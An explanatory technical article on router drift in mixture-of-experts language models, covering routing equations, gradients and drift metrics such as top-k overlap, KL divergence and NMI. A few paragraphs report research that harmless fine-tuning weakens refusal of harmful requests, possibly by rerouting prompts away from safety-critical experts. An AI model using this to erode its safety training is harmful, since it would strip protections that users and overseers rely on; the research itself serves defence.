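# Router drift when mixture-of-experts models are fine-tuned

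## What a router does and what fine-tuning can change

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in its layers. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), a small component in each of these layers, the router, chooses only a few experts to run. Developers like this design because they can make a model larger without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

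Most mixture-of-experts models are fine-tuned after pretraining on general text. Fine-tuning changes which experts the router chooses, sometimes for inputs that look nothing like the new data. Router drift is the difference in how a model routes the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. Researchers study it partly because a model whose routing has changed may lose ability or run less efficiently, and because some of them think drift makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

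### From hidden state to layer output

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts. The vector it receives for each token is the token's hidden state, written *h* below.

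The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by *h* gives that expert's router logit, a raw score that can be any real number. A function such as softmax then converts the logits *z* into positive scores that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Under top-k routing, the layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. Each selected expert processes *h*, and the layer multiplies each output by that expert's routing weight *g* and adds up the results. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router's scores. With both kinds of expert, the output of the layer is

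$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(z)} g_i\,E_i(h) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{N_s} E_j^{\mathrm{shared}}(h)$$

where $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert *i* and $N_s$ is the number of shared experts, which may be zero. The model adds *y* to the vector it already had for the token and passes the sum to the next layer.

The running example from here on is a layer with four experts, A to D, no shared expert and *k* = 2. For some token the router logits are (2.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0.2). Softmax turns them into probabilities of about (0.431, 0.261, 0.236, 0.071), so the layer runs A and B and returns 0.431 times A's output plus 0.261 times B's. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for its openly documented model of the same name. Expert C contributes nothing, although its logit is only 0.1 below B's. If C's logit rose above B's, B's weight would fall from about a quarter to zero in one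 step. *ReMoE* (2024), which proposes a smoother kind of router, illustrates the same jump with a weight that drops from 0.51 to 0.

Models convert logits to weights in different ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a router that passes each logit through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then rescales the selected scores so that they sum to one. Raising one logit under softmax lowers every other expert's probability, whereas a sigmoid score depends only on its own logit. In the example, the four sigmoid scores would be about (0.881, 0.818, 0.802, 0.550). A and B would still be selected, because both functions preserve the order of the logits, but their rescaled weights would be 0.519 and 0.481, compared with 0.622 and 0.378 for softmax scores rescaled the same way.

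DeepSeek-V3 also adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the top *k*, but leaves the bias out when it computes the weights. A bias of 0.02 on C would be enough for C to replace B, and a comparison of logits alone would not show that switch.

DeepSeek-V4 replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function. In its first few layers, it also replaces learned routing with a fixed hash function that assigns experts by token ID. Further training can't change how those layers route a given token as long as the developers keep that function.

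### Shared experts and real configurations

Shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that every token needs, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes them as a way of separating common abilities from conditional ones. The router does not control which tokens reach a shared expert, so router drift cannot take tokens away from it, though training can still change what the expert computes. The survey also notes that the large Qwen3-235B-A22B model has no shared experts. Muennighoff and colleagues left them out of OLMoE after finding them ineffective in their experiments.

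The four models below differ considerably in how finely they divide work among experts. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B match Alibaba's Qwen model card, and those for Llama 4 Scout match Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) list all four among the models they fine-tuned in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*.

| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Active / total parameters |
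|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 1.3B / 6.9B |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 2.4B / 15.7B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 3.3B / 30.5B |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 1 | 1 | 17B / 109B |

The effect of a changed routing choice therefore depends on the model. A token that switches experts in a Llama 4 Scout layer replaces its only routed expert and keeps only the shared one, whereas a token that swaps one expert in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer keeps the other seven. But the Qwen model selects eight experts in each of its 48 layers, or 384 per token, so a small change can show up in many more places.

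### Kinds of further training

Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token, as in the original run, but on a large new body of text. Developers use it to add a language or a technical field, or to lengthen the text a model can handle at once. Meta describes a stage like this for Llama 4, called mid-training, which included specialised datasets for long inputs. The volume of text can be very large, so routing has many training steps in which to change.

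Supervised fine-tuning uses a smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Training raises the probability of each answer given its prompt. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model may change, including those of the experts and the router. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs far fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices whose product the model adds to selected weight matrices. The developer chooses these weight matrices, which in an MoE model may or may not include the routers'. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE with LoRA, they adapted only two of the matrices in each attention step. This gave them about 1.0 million trainable parameters, or 0.0152% of the model, none of which belonged to a router. The routers' choices could still change, because attention helps produce the hidden states that the routers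 take as input.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model trains on its own answers, the training text changes as the model changes.

Developers commonly chain these stages. Meta says it trained Llama 4 with light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek also calls these versions experts, but they are whole models, unrelated to the experts inside a layer. Comparing the first and last models in such a sequence measures the total drift but doesn't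 show which stage produced it.

### Drift, fluctuation and changes inside the experts

Training can alter several parts of the layer equation: the hidden state *h*, the set of selected experts, their routing weights, and the experts themselves. Router drift is a change in the selected set or the weights. If fine-tuning changes expert B but the router still chooses A and B with weights of 0.431 and 0.261, the layer's output changes without router drift. If the experts stay the same but the router selects C instead of B, the router has drifted, and the output changes because a different expert has processed the token. Full fine-tuning usually changes both the experts and the routing, and the model's final answer does not show which change was responsible. Attributing a change in behaviour to routing therefore requires an experiment that separates the two effects, for instance by holding either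 the experts or the routing fixed.

Routing fluctuation is the switching of tokens between experts from step to step during training. It is easy to confuse with router drift, which also involves tokens changing experts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) drew attention to it in *StableMoE*, for models that send each token to a single expert. They followed a set of validation tokens throughout the training of one such model, BASE Layer, and noted the last step at which each token's expert differed from its final one. For 40.9% of tokens, that step came after the first fifth of training, and for 15.4%, after four fifths. They worried that this was wasteful, because the same input updates several experts during training but only one of them processes it afterward.

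This is a strict test, since a single late change in routing is enough to count a token as unsettled. Comparisons between consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) show more stability. *Grouter* (2026) feeds an identical batch to successive checkpoints, such as those at 1 billion and 2 billion training tokens, and finds that expert assignments change a lot early in training and then settle towards a steady state. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise report that OLMoE's routing settles early in pretraining. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) uses the term "router change rate" for the share of expert activation decisions that differ between consecutive checkpoints.

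Drift is the difference in routing between the model before further training and the model after it. A token that switches from experts A and B to A and C, then back to A and B, has fluctuated twice but has not drifted. If a token instead switches once, early in training, and stays with its new experts, it adds almost nothing to the fluctuation but counts fully as drift. A low rate of change late in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the router is still near where it started.

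### What drift might cost

By the end of pretraining, a router's choices carry information about which experts suit which tokens, and drift during fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could damage that information. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, trained Moonlight-16B-A3B, a model with 64 routed experts per layer, on 20,000 mathematics examples. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 29.44 on three mathematics benchmarks. The same training with an added bias that pulled the router towards its original choices gave 45.77. The gap is large for a change that acts only on routing, but Lee and colleagues also report that the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depends on the model.

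Routing affects efficiency because large MoE models spread their experts over many processors. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, some processors are overloaded while others are idle. Pretraining usually limits this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty for distributing tokens unevenly among experts. Later router drift can upset the balance.

The second question is whether drift weakens refusal. Refusal training is the part of safety training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, typically through supervised examples and reinforcement learning from human ratings. It was known to be fragile before anyone looked at routers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions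 and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless dataset, raised the share from 0.6% to 12.1% and from 4.5% to 23.9%, respectively.

The Llama result is the more useful one here because Llama-2-7b-Chat is a dense model, with no experts or router, so every token passes through the same weights. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its results cannot show whether routing played a part. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against harmlessness. Either could also happen in an MoE model whose routing did not change.

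Kim and colleagues argue that MoE models have an additional weakness. They say that refusal depends on safety-critical experts, which harmful prompts consistently activate, and that fine-tuning sends those prompts to other experts even when the new data are harmless. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the change in routing accounts for some of the drop in refusals. The drop alone is not enough, because Llama-2, which has no router, also refused less after harmless fine-tuning.

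## How training sends a token to a different expert

A router ranks experts by score and keeps the top *k*, so a token changes experts only when training changes that ranking. The scores depend on the router's weight matrix *W* and the token's hidden state *h*. In models such as DeepSeek-V3, they also depend on each expert's selection bias *b*. Further training can change all three, so freezing *W* removes only one source of drift.

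### Router weights, hidden states and biases

Take one token at one layer. Let $W$ and $h$ be the values before fine-tuning and $W'$ and $h'$ the values after it. The logits go from $Wh$ to $W'h'$, and subtracting and adding $Wh'$ splits the change in two:

$$W'h' - Wh = (W' - W)h' + W(h' - h)$$

The term $(W'-W)h'$ is the effect of the new router weights. The term $W(h'-h)$ is the change that the new hidden state would cause with the old router. If a model adds the bias directly to the logits before ranking them, the ranking scores change by a further $b'-b$. DeepSeek-V3 adds its bias after the sigmoid, so its ranking scores change by

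$$\sigma(W'h') - \sigma(Wh) + (b' - b)$$

and the split applies to the logits inside the sigmoid.

The split is exact but not unique. Using $W'h$ as the middle step gives $(W'-W)h + W'(h'-h)$, which counts the interaction between the two changes under the hidden state instead of the router. A change of expert is also harder to divide between the two causes than a change in a logit. Suppose expert C's logit is 0.1 below expert B's, and the new router weights and the new hidden state each close 0.06 of the gap. C overtakes B, but neither change would have been enough alone.

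Training can change a token's hidden state by altering the word embeddings, or the attention steps or experts in earlier layers. The hidden state can also change because an earlier router sent the token to a different expert, so one switch can cause others in later layers. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, saw a sign of this dependence in a small model that routes tokens to whole groups of layers. When they shuffled the routing in one block at a time, the increases in loss added up to 0.312, but shuffling every block at once raised the loss by 0.398. They conclude that later routers depend on features that earlier routing helped produce.

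Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, separated the effects of *W* and *h* in merged models, which combine the weights of several specialised models without retraining them together. For each token, they gave the original router the merged model's hidden state, and the merged router the original model's hidden state. They tested three model families with two merging methods each. Merging changed the selected experts in 26.5% to 54.3% of cases, where a case is one token at one layer. In 77.7% to 96.9% of the changed cases, the new hidden state alone altered the original selection but the new router weights alone did not. The reverse was true in at most 1.8% of the changed cases.

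The router's weights and its input could contribute in different proportions during fine-tuning, for instance if a developer trains the router at a high learning rate. The test also works one layer at a time, so when an earlier router alters the hidden state, the test counts that as a changed input. But the hidden state clearly matters in fine-tuned models too. When Chu and colleagues trained a model on new text with its routers frozen, more than a fifth of its expert choices still changed.

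### Why a small change moves some tokens and not others

Fine-tuning can send a token to a different expert even if the router does not change. In the four-expert layer from the previous section, the router has the rows below, and the token's hidden state is initially (1.5, 1.4, 1). Suppose that fine-tuning changes the earlier layers and moves the hidden state to (1.44, 1.46, 1).

| Expert | Router row | Logit before | Logit after |
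|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| D | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

C now leads B by 0.02, so the layer runs A and C. B's softmax weight falls from 0.261 to zero, and C's rises from zero to 0.251. The hidden state has moved by less than 4% of its length.

The margin is the gap between the *k*-th highest logit and the next one down. For this token, it is 0.1 before fine-tuning. If every logit moves by less than half the margin, the selected set cannot change. A selected expert's logit would fall by less than 0.05 and an unselected expert's would rise by less than 0.05, too little to close the gap. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) gives a short proof for any *k*. In the example, B and C each moved by 0.06, just over the limit of 0.05. In a model with a selection bias, the same argument applies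 to the scores after the model adds the bias.

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) tested this condition by perturbing logits and hidden states in six checkpoints. The selection did not change in any of the 150,095 cases where the perturbation met the condition. Because the rule is a theorem, this result mainly checks the measurements.

Exceeding half the margin does not force a switch. If the hidden state had moved to (1.56, 1.46, 1), B and C would both have gained 0.06 and kept their order. C replaces B only if it gains more than 0.1 on B. With a fixed router, that gain is

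$$(w_C - w_B)\cdot(h' - h)$$

where $w_B$ and $w_C$ are the two experts' rows in the router. The direction of the movement therefore matters as much as its size. A move from the original hidden state to (1.5, 1.4, 1.5) is about six times as long as the one that caused the switch. It raises A's logit to 3.0 and D's to 0.3 and leaves the selection as it was.

In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and Kulibaba (2026) studied trained models. They isolated the part of the hidden state that controls each router and tried to predict it from one layer to the next. They did the same for general representations of equal rank. The general representations were often easier to predict, but the router-specific ones preserved the model's expert choices much better. A hidden state can therefore look nearly unchanged by an overall measure and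 still produce different expert choices.

Tokens also differ in how far their logits can shift before they switch experts. A token at (1.8, 1.1, 1) has B ahead of C by 0.7, and the shift that made the first token switch would leave B still ahead, at 1.74 to 1.16. If few tokens switch experts after fine-tuning, the logits may have moved very little, or most tokens may have had wide margins before it.

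### The router's gradient

When the router itself is trainable, the gradient of the loss determines how its logits move. Let $S$ be the set of selected experts and let $y = \sum_{i\in S} p_i E_i$ be their combined output, where $p$ is the softmax over all experts and $E_i$ is short for $E_i(h)$. Shared experts don't enter the calculation, because their outputs don't depend on the logits. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $y$. The top-*k* step jumps from one set to another, so standard training treats $S$ as fixed and differentiates only the weights. For softmax, $\partial p_i/\partial z_j = p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$, where the bracket is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Summing over the selected experts gives

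$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j\,\delta\cdot(E_j - y) & \text{if } j \text{ is selected} \\ -\,p_j\,\delta\cdot y & \text{if } j \text{ is not selected} \end{cases}$$

For a selected expert, $\delta\cdot(E_j - y)$ is the rate at which the loss would change if the output moved from the current mixture towards that expert's output. If it is negative, the move would reduce the loss, so gradient descent raises the expert's logit.

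The gradient of an unselected expert's logit holds no information about what that expert would have contributed, because the layer never computed its output. Raising an unselected logit under softmax takes probability away from the selected experts and so shrinks $y$. The update therefore raises every unselected logit if a smaller $y$ would lower the loss, and lowers them all if a larger $y$ would.

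Many models rescale the selected weights to sum to one. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves that, for softmax, this is the same as taking a softmax over the selected logits alone. The unselected logits then have no effect on the output. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient for this case and finds that it is exactly zero for every unselected expert.

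*Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out the layer equations for softmax and sigmoid scores, with and without rescaling. Differentiating these equations gives the gradients below, where $s_j$ is a sigmoid score and $g_j$ is a rescaled weight. OLMoE uses the version in the first row, and DeepSeek-V3 uses the version in the last row.

| Score | Rescaled | Selected expert *j* | Unselected expert *j* |
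|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | $p_j\,\delta\cdot(E_j - y)$ | $-p_j\,\delta\cdot y$ |
| Softmax | Yes | $g_j\,\delta\cdot(E_j - y)$ | 0 |
| Sigmoid | No | $s_j(1-s_j)\,\delta\cdot E_j$ | 0 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | $g_j(1-s_j)\,\delta\cdot(E_j - y)$ | 0 |

When *k* is 1, rescaling makes $y$ equal to the selected expert's output. The gradient for that expert's router score is then zero too, so the main loss cannot train the router.

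### Why an expert that drops out may not return

For the original token, with A and B selected, suppose that moving the output along A's output would lower the loss at a rate of 1, and moving it along B's would raise the loss at a rate of 0.5. Without rescaling, the softmax gradients for A, B, C and D are about (−0.302, 0.209, 0.071, 0.021). Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so A rises and the others fall, with B falling fastest. With rescaling, the gradients are (−0.353, 0.353, 0, 0), so the logits for C and D don't change. After enough steps, B drops below C in both versions. C then replaces B because B did badly on this token, without any test of whether C will do better.

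Once C is selected, its output affects the gradient. If C makes the mixture worse, its logit falls and B may be selected again. If C is adequate, it can stay selected even when B would now be better, because this token no longer produces a gradient that depends on B's output. B can still return if tokens that continue to use it change its row in the router, if the hidden state moves again, or if a load-balancing loss raises the logits of underused experts.

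Wang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *VER*, trained a new router to choose among frozen vision experts for robot control, using ten random seeds. In some runs the router's use of each expert stopped changing after about 10 epochs, and the pattern it settled on varied considerably with the seed. The patterns became more consistent when they started with every expert active and gradually reduced *k*. Success on a pen-handling task rose from 77.3% to 81.3%, but the gain is uncertain because they used only three seeds and the standard deviation without the change was 8.3 points. Chance should matter less in a pretrained language model, because its router starts with choices that already suit its experts, while theirs started from random weights.

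Other researchers see the same weakness in language models. *ProbMoE* (2026) argues that ordinary top-*k* training explores few alternative sets of experts and can reinforce routing that is already concentrated. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a workaround, the straight-through method, which ignores the top-*k* step when computing gradients, so they reach every expert's routing weight.

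### Feedback between router and experts

Routing also determines which experts a token trains. Jin and colleagues show that a token's direct gradient for a selected expert's parameters is proportional to that expert's routing weight, and that unselected experts get none. With rescaled weights of 0.622 and 0.378, the token would train A about 1.6 times as strongly as B, other things being equal. If this training improves A on such tokens, $\delta\cdot(E_A - y)$ tends to become more negative and the router raises A's logit. A then gets more weight and more training on similar tokens.

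The process slows once A supplies nearly all of the output, because $y$ is then close to A's own output and the router's gradient for A approaches zero. By then, the router may already be sending most tokens of that kind to A, and the experts A replaced have had little training on them.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, found an extreme case in models that forecast time series. They attached five experts and a router to a pretrained model called MOMENT and allowed some of the model's own layers to train. In 7 of 12 settings, the router ended up sending every input to one expert. This created feedback, because the other experts received no gradient while the favoured expert's gradients changed the trainable layers to suit it. In one comparison, MOMENT's router collapsed in about 40 steps, while another model, Timer-XL, still used its experts almost evenly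 after 400 steps of the same training. MOMENT normalises away each input's mean and scale before the router receives it, and Timer-XL does not. When Phan and colleagues turned off this normalisation in MOMENT, the router went back to using several experts, so the feedback here led to collapse only when the router could not tell its inputs apart.

In continual learning, where a model trains on one task after another, the feedback can also lead the router to send an old input to a new expert while training changes how the old expert responds to it. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this misaligned co-drift in *PASs-MoE*. Their experts are LoRA modules added to a frozen model that handles images and text. They replaced the separate router with weights computed from each expert's response to the input. Average accuracy after seven tasks rose from 43.36 to 46.31, and the average accuracy lost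 on earlier tasks fell from 6.64 points to 4.24. This fits their explanation, but the new weights may also have helped for reasons unrelated to drift.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, analysed a much simpler system, with linear regression tasks and one selected expert at a time. They proved that each expert comes to specialise in one task or a group of similar ones. But the system settles only if training stops updating the router after enough rounds, because new tasks would otherwise keep changing it. Their training loss also includes a term that favours sending similar tasks to the same expert. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

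### Why inputs absent from the new data move too

Fine-tuning on mathematics can change the experts that process a poem, because both kinds of text use the same router matrix. If *r* is the vector of logit gradients for a training token with hidden state *h*, the gradient for the whole router matrix is $rh^\top$, as Jin and colleagues derive. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\, rh^\top$ from *W*. For any other token, with hidden state *u*, the logits then change by

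$$-\eta\,(h\cdot u)\,r$$

The update changes the logits of every other token whose hidden state $u$ is not orthogonal to $h$. Those logits move in the same direction as the training token's if $h\cdot u$ is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

With the rescaled gradients from the running example and a learning rate of 0.02, one update on the training token changes which experts the router selects for a second token, but not for the training token itself. The second token is not in the training data and has *u* = (1, 0.98, 1.2). Its logits are (2.4, 1.0, 0.98, 0.24), so the router initially selects A and B, but B leads C by only 0.02. The update lowers B's logit for this token by 0.029, and C replaces B. For the training token, B's logit falls by 0.037, from 1.5 to 1.463, and stays above C's 1.4.

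Training adds up many such updates, which may reinforce or cancel one another. A narrow dataset probably produces more similar hidden states, so its updates reinforce one another more. Adam and related optimisers also rescale each entry of the gradient, so the formula only roughly predicts the actual change.

The earlier layers are shared as well. After Kim and colleagues applied LoRA to OLMoE's attention matrices, every prompt had to pass through the changed attention layers, whatever its subject. The resulting changes in hidden states may build up with depth, since each layer works on the output of the previous ones. *SAME* (2026), which studies models that learn a series of image-and-text tasks, concludes that router drift is stronger in deep layers than in early ones. Its evidence is indirect because it compares routing between tasks at each depth instead of tracking how the same token's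 routing changed. Different tasks used the experts almost equally in the first layer, but by layer 20 each task favoured particular experts.

Each expert in a layer has a single selection bias, which applies to every token regardless of subject. If few tokens in the new data go to expert C and the developer's balancing rule raises C's bias, C's selection score rises by the same amount on every input. In the sigmoid version of the running example, an increase of 0.02 would move the token from B to C even if *W* and *h* had not changed.

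## How routing drift is measured

Fine-tuning can send a token to a different expert while barely changing its router logits, or change the logits a great deal without changing the token's experts. No single number captures both effects, so researchers use several measures of router drift. Some compare the original and fine-tuned models token by token, while others add up expert use over many tokens and compare the totals.

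### Which experts each token uses

Top-k overlap is the share of a token's selected experts that two checkpoints have in common. If $S_t$ and $S'_t$ are the sets selected for token *t* before and after fine-tuning, the overlap across *N* tokens in one layer is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{|S_t \cap S'_t|}{k}$$

A value of 1 means that every token kept all its experts, and 0 means that no token kept any. The measure ignores routing weights and the order of the selected experts.

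Router saturation, which Muennighoff and colleagues defined for OLMoE, is calculated the same way as top-*k* overlap but uses the final checkpoint of a training run as the reference. *Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to compare a model before and after continued pretraining, which makes it identical to top-*k* overlap. Muennighoff and colleagues also compute a version for *k* = 1 that checks only the highest-scoring expert. If A and B swap ranks in the running example, top-2 overlap stays at 1 but top-1 overlap falls to 0.

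Random choices also overlap, by *k*/*E* on average if all *E* experts are used equally. Muennighoff and colleagues give this as 12.5% for 8 experts out of 64 and 1.6% for one out of 64. In the four-expert example it is 50%, so an overlap of 0.5 there is no better than chance. Uneven use raises the figure. If expert *i* processes a fraction $f_i$ of tokens before fine-tuning and $f'_i$ after it, unrelated choices overlap by $\sum_i f_i f'_i / k$ on average. For example, if every token in both models uses A, and its second expert is B, C or D equally often, chance overlap is 67%.

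Overlap measurements should exclude shared experts, which run for every token. In the *FLAME-MoE* models (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025), two of the eight active experts are shared, so counting them would keep the overlap at 25% or more even if all six routed experts changed. For its models with two shared experts, *On DeepSeekMoE* compares only the six routed experts.

### Following tokens through training

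The router change rate measures how much expert choices change between neighbouring checkpoints. One way to compute it is to subtract the checkpoints' top-k overlap from 1. The result depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint, and it doesn't show whether changes accumulate or cancel out. When 2% of expert choices change in each of 20 intervals, total drift could be 40% if no choice changes twice, or zero if every change is later reversed.

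The last fluctuation step, which Dai and colleagues used for BASE Layer, shows when a token's routing settles, but not how far it has moved from the starting model. The measure also becomes stricter as *k*, the number of experts per token, increases. If all eight of a token's experts in a layer must match the final set, a change in any one makes the token count as unsettled.

### How far the routing weights move

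KL divergence compares a token's full set of routing probabilities. With *p* for the starting model and *p′* for the fine-tuned one, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities match and has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The table gives the divergence for two changes in the running example, whose logits start at (2.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0.2).

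| Logits after fine-tuning | Selected experts and weights | Top-2 overlap with the start | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A 0.431, B 0.261 | 1 | 0 |
| (2.0, 1.44, 1.46, 0.2) | A 0.431, C 0.251 | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| (4.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0.2) | A 0.848, B 0.070 | 1 | 0.46 |

When C narrowly overtakes B, the overlap halves. The KL divergence is tiny because B and C have nearly equal probabilities before and after the switch, even though the layer stops using B's output. When A's logit rises to 4.0, the overlap stays at 1, but A's weight nearly doubles and B's falls by almost three quarters. The KL divergence is then about 500 times as large as for the switch from B to C. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly warn that the router's probabilities can change even when router saturation is 100%.

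If a switch comes only from a selection bias like DeepSeek-V3's, the KL divergence between the routing scores is exactly zero.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. For A's rise, reversing them changes the divergence from 0.46 to 0.37. If only the selected experts' rescaled weights are compared, the switch from B to C has an infinite KL divergence, because B's weight falls from 0.378 to zero. Sigmoid scores need rescaling before KL divergence is computed, because they do not sum to one.

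Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. It is about 0.26 for the switch from B to C, using the rescaled weights. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a value is ambiguous without a label.

Kim and colleagues define safety routing drift as a KL divergence on harmful prompts. Their measure is therefore sensitive to changes in routing weight even when the selected experts stay the same, and relatively insensitive to switches between nearly tied experts.

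### Expert totals can hide movement

Lee and colleagues also compare how much use each expert gets overall. If $u_i$ and $u'_i$ are expert *i*'s shares of all selections before and after fine-tuning, the total variation distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |u_i - u'_i|$$

A value of 0.1 means that at least a tenth of the selections moved to other experts. The true share may be much higher, because movements in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Lee and colleagues apply the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the same totals, so their measure also misses movements that cancel.

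Before fine-tuning, the router in the four-expert layer might send one token to A and B and another to C and D. If fine-tuning swaps these assignments, each expert still processes one token, so the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both zero. But top-k overlap is zero because neither token kept an expert.

Maximum routing imbalance, introduced by Thérien and colleagues, is the share of tokens that the busiest expert in a layer receives. It is a proxy for the worst-case delay in that layer. Drift appears as a change in this share on the same text after fine-tuning. The measure does not identify the busiest expert, so it stays the same if expert A's excess load moves to expert B. In the two-token example, it is 50% both before and after fine-tuning.

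Published values can be compared only after checking their denominators. Thérien and colleagues' formula divides by the number of tokens. For their models with 31 routed experts and *k* = 3, the lowest possible result would then be 3/31, or 9.7%, which occurs when routing is perfectly even. But the medians they report for these models range from about 3.5% to 5.8%. They appear to have divided by the number of expert selections instead, which would make the minimum 1/31, or 3.2%.

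### Which experts work together

Experts co-activate when the router selects them for the same token. To compare these patterns, Lee and colleagues draw a graph for each layer, with experts as points and the frequency of each pair as the strength of the line between them. They keep the strongest tenth of the lines and run the Louvain algorithm, which groups experts into communities with unusually strong internal connections. They then compare the groupings *X* and *Y* from the two models using normalised mutual information (NMI):

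$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2I(X;Y)}{H(X)+H(Y)}$$

Here *I* measures how much an expert's group in one model reveals about its group in the other, and *H* measures how varied each grouping is. NMI is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. NMI doesn't show whether particular tokens kept their experts. In the two-token example, A is still paired with B and C with D, so the communities are unchanged and NMI is 1.

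NMI also depends heavily on the share of lines kept in the graph. For one model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics, NMI was 0.729 with 5% of the lines, 0.580 with 10% and 0.410 with 20%. NMI is uninformative when the starting model has no clear communities. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses its experts almost evenly, and all four of its fine-tuned versions scored within 0.02 of one another, near 0.49.

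A fine-tuned model can have high NMI even if it has lost useful routing. In one control, Lee and colleagues trained a model while forcing tokens through experts chosen from a scrambled version of the original routing, then removed the constraint before measuring. This model's NMI was 0.642, slightly above the 0.631 of their main method, but its average benchmark score was 3.59, compared with 28.27 for the main method. They attribute the high NMI to the measure's poor resolution on weakly grouped graphs.

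Thérien and colleagues measure changes in co-activation without grouping experts into communities. For each ordered pair of experts, they calculate how often the second is active when the first is, then take the median absolute change across pairs. This median can stay near zero even if a few pairs that often activated together stop doing so.

Another measure, vocabulary specialisation, tracks how often each vocabulary item goes to a particular expert. Drift can be studied by matching each item to the expert that processed it most often before continued pretraining, then checking how often that expert still processes it. This reveals broad changes for particular words but averages over the contexts in which a word appears.

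### What a reported value depends on

All these measures describe routing only on the probe text used. Lee and colleagues used about 5,000 tokens per subject, held out from the fine-tuning data. Thérien and colleagues used 20 million held-out tokens of English web text, code and German. Small drift on mathematics is weak evidence of small drift on harmful prompts, which may have narrower margins or hidden states that moved further.

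The original and fine-tuned models must process the same text. If each writes its own answer, the measured difference in routing reflects differences in wording as well as drift. *On DeepSeekMoE* measures routing on natural sequences instead of isolated words, which matters because a token's hidden state depends on the text before it.

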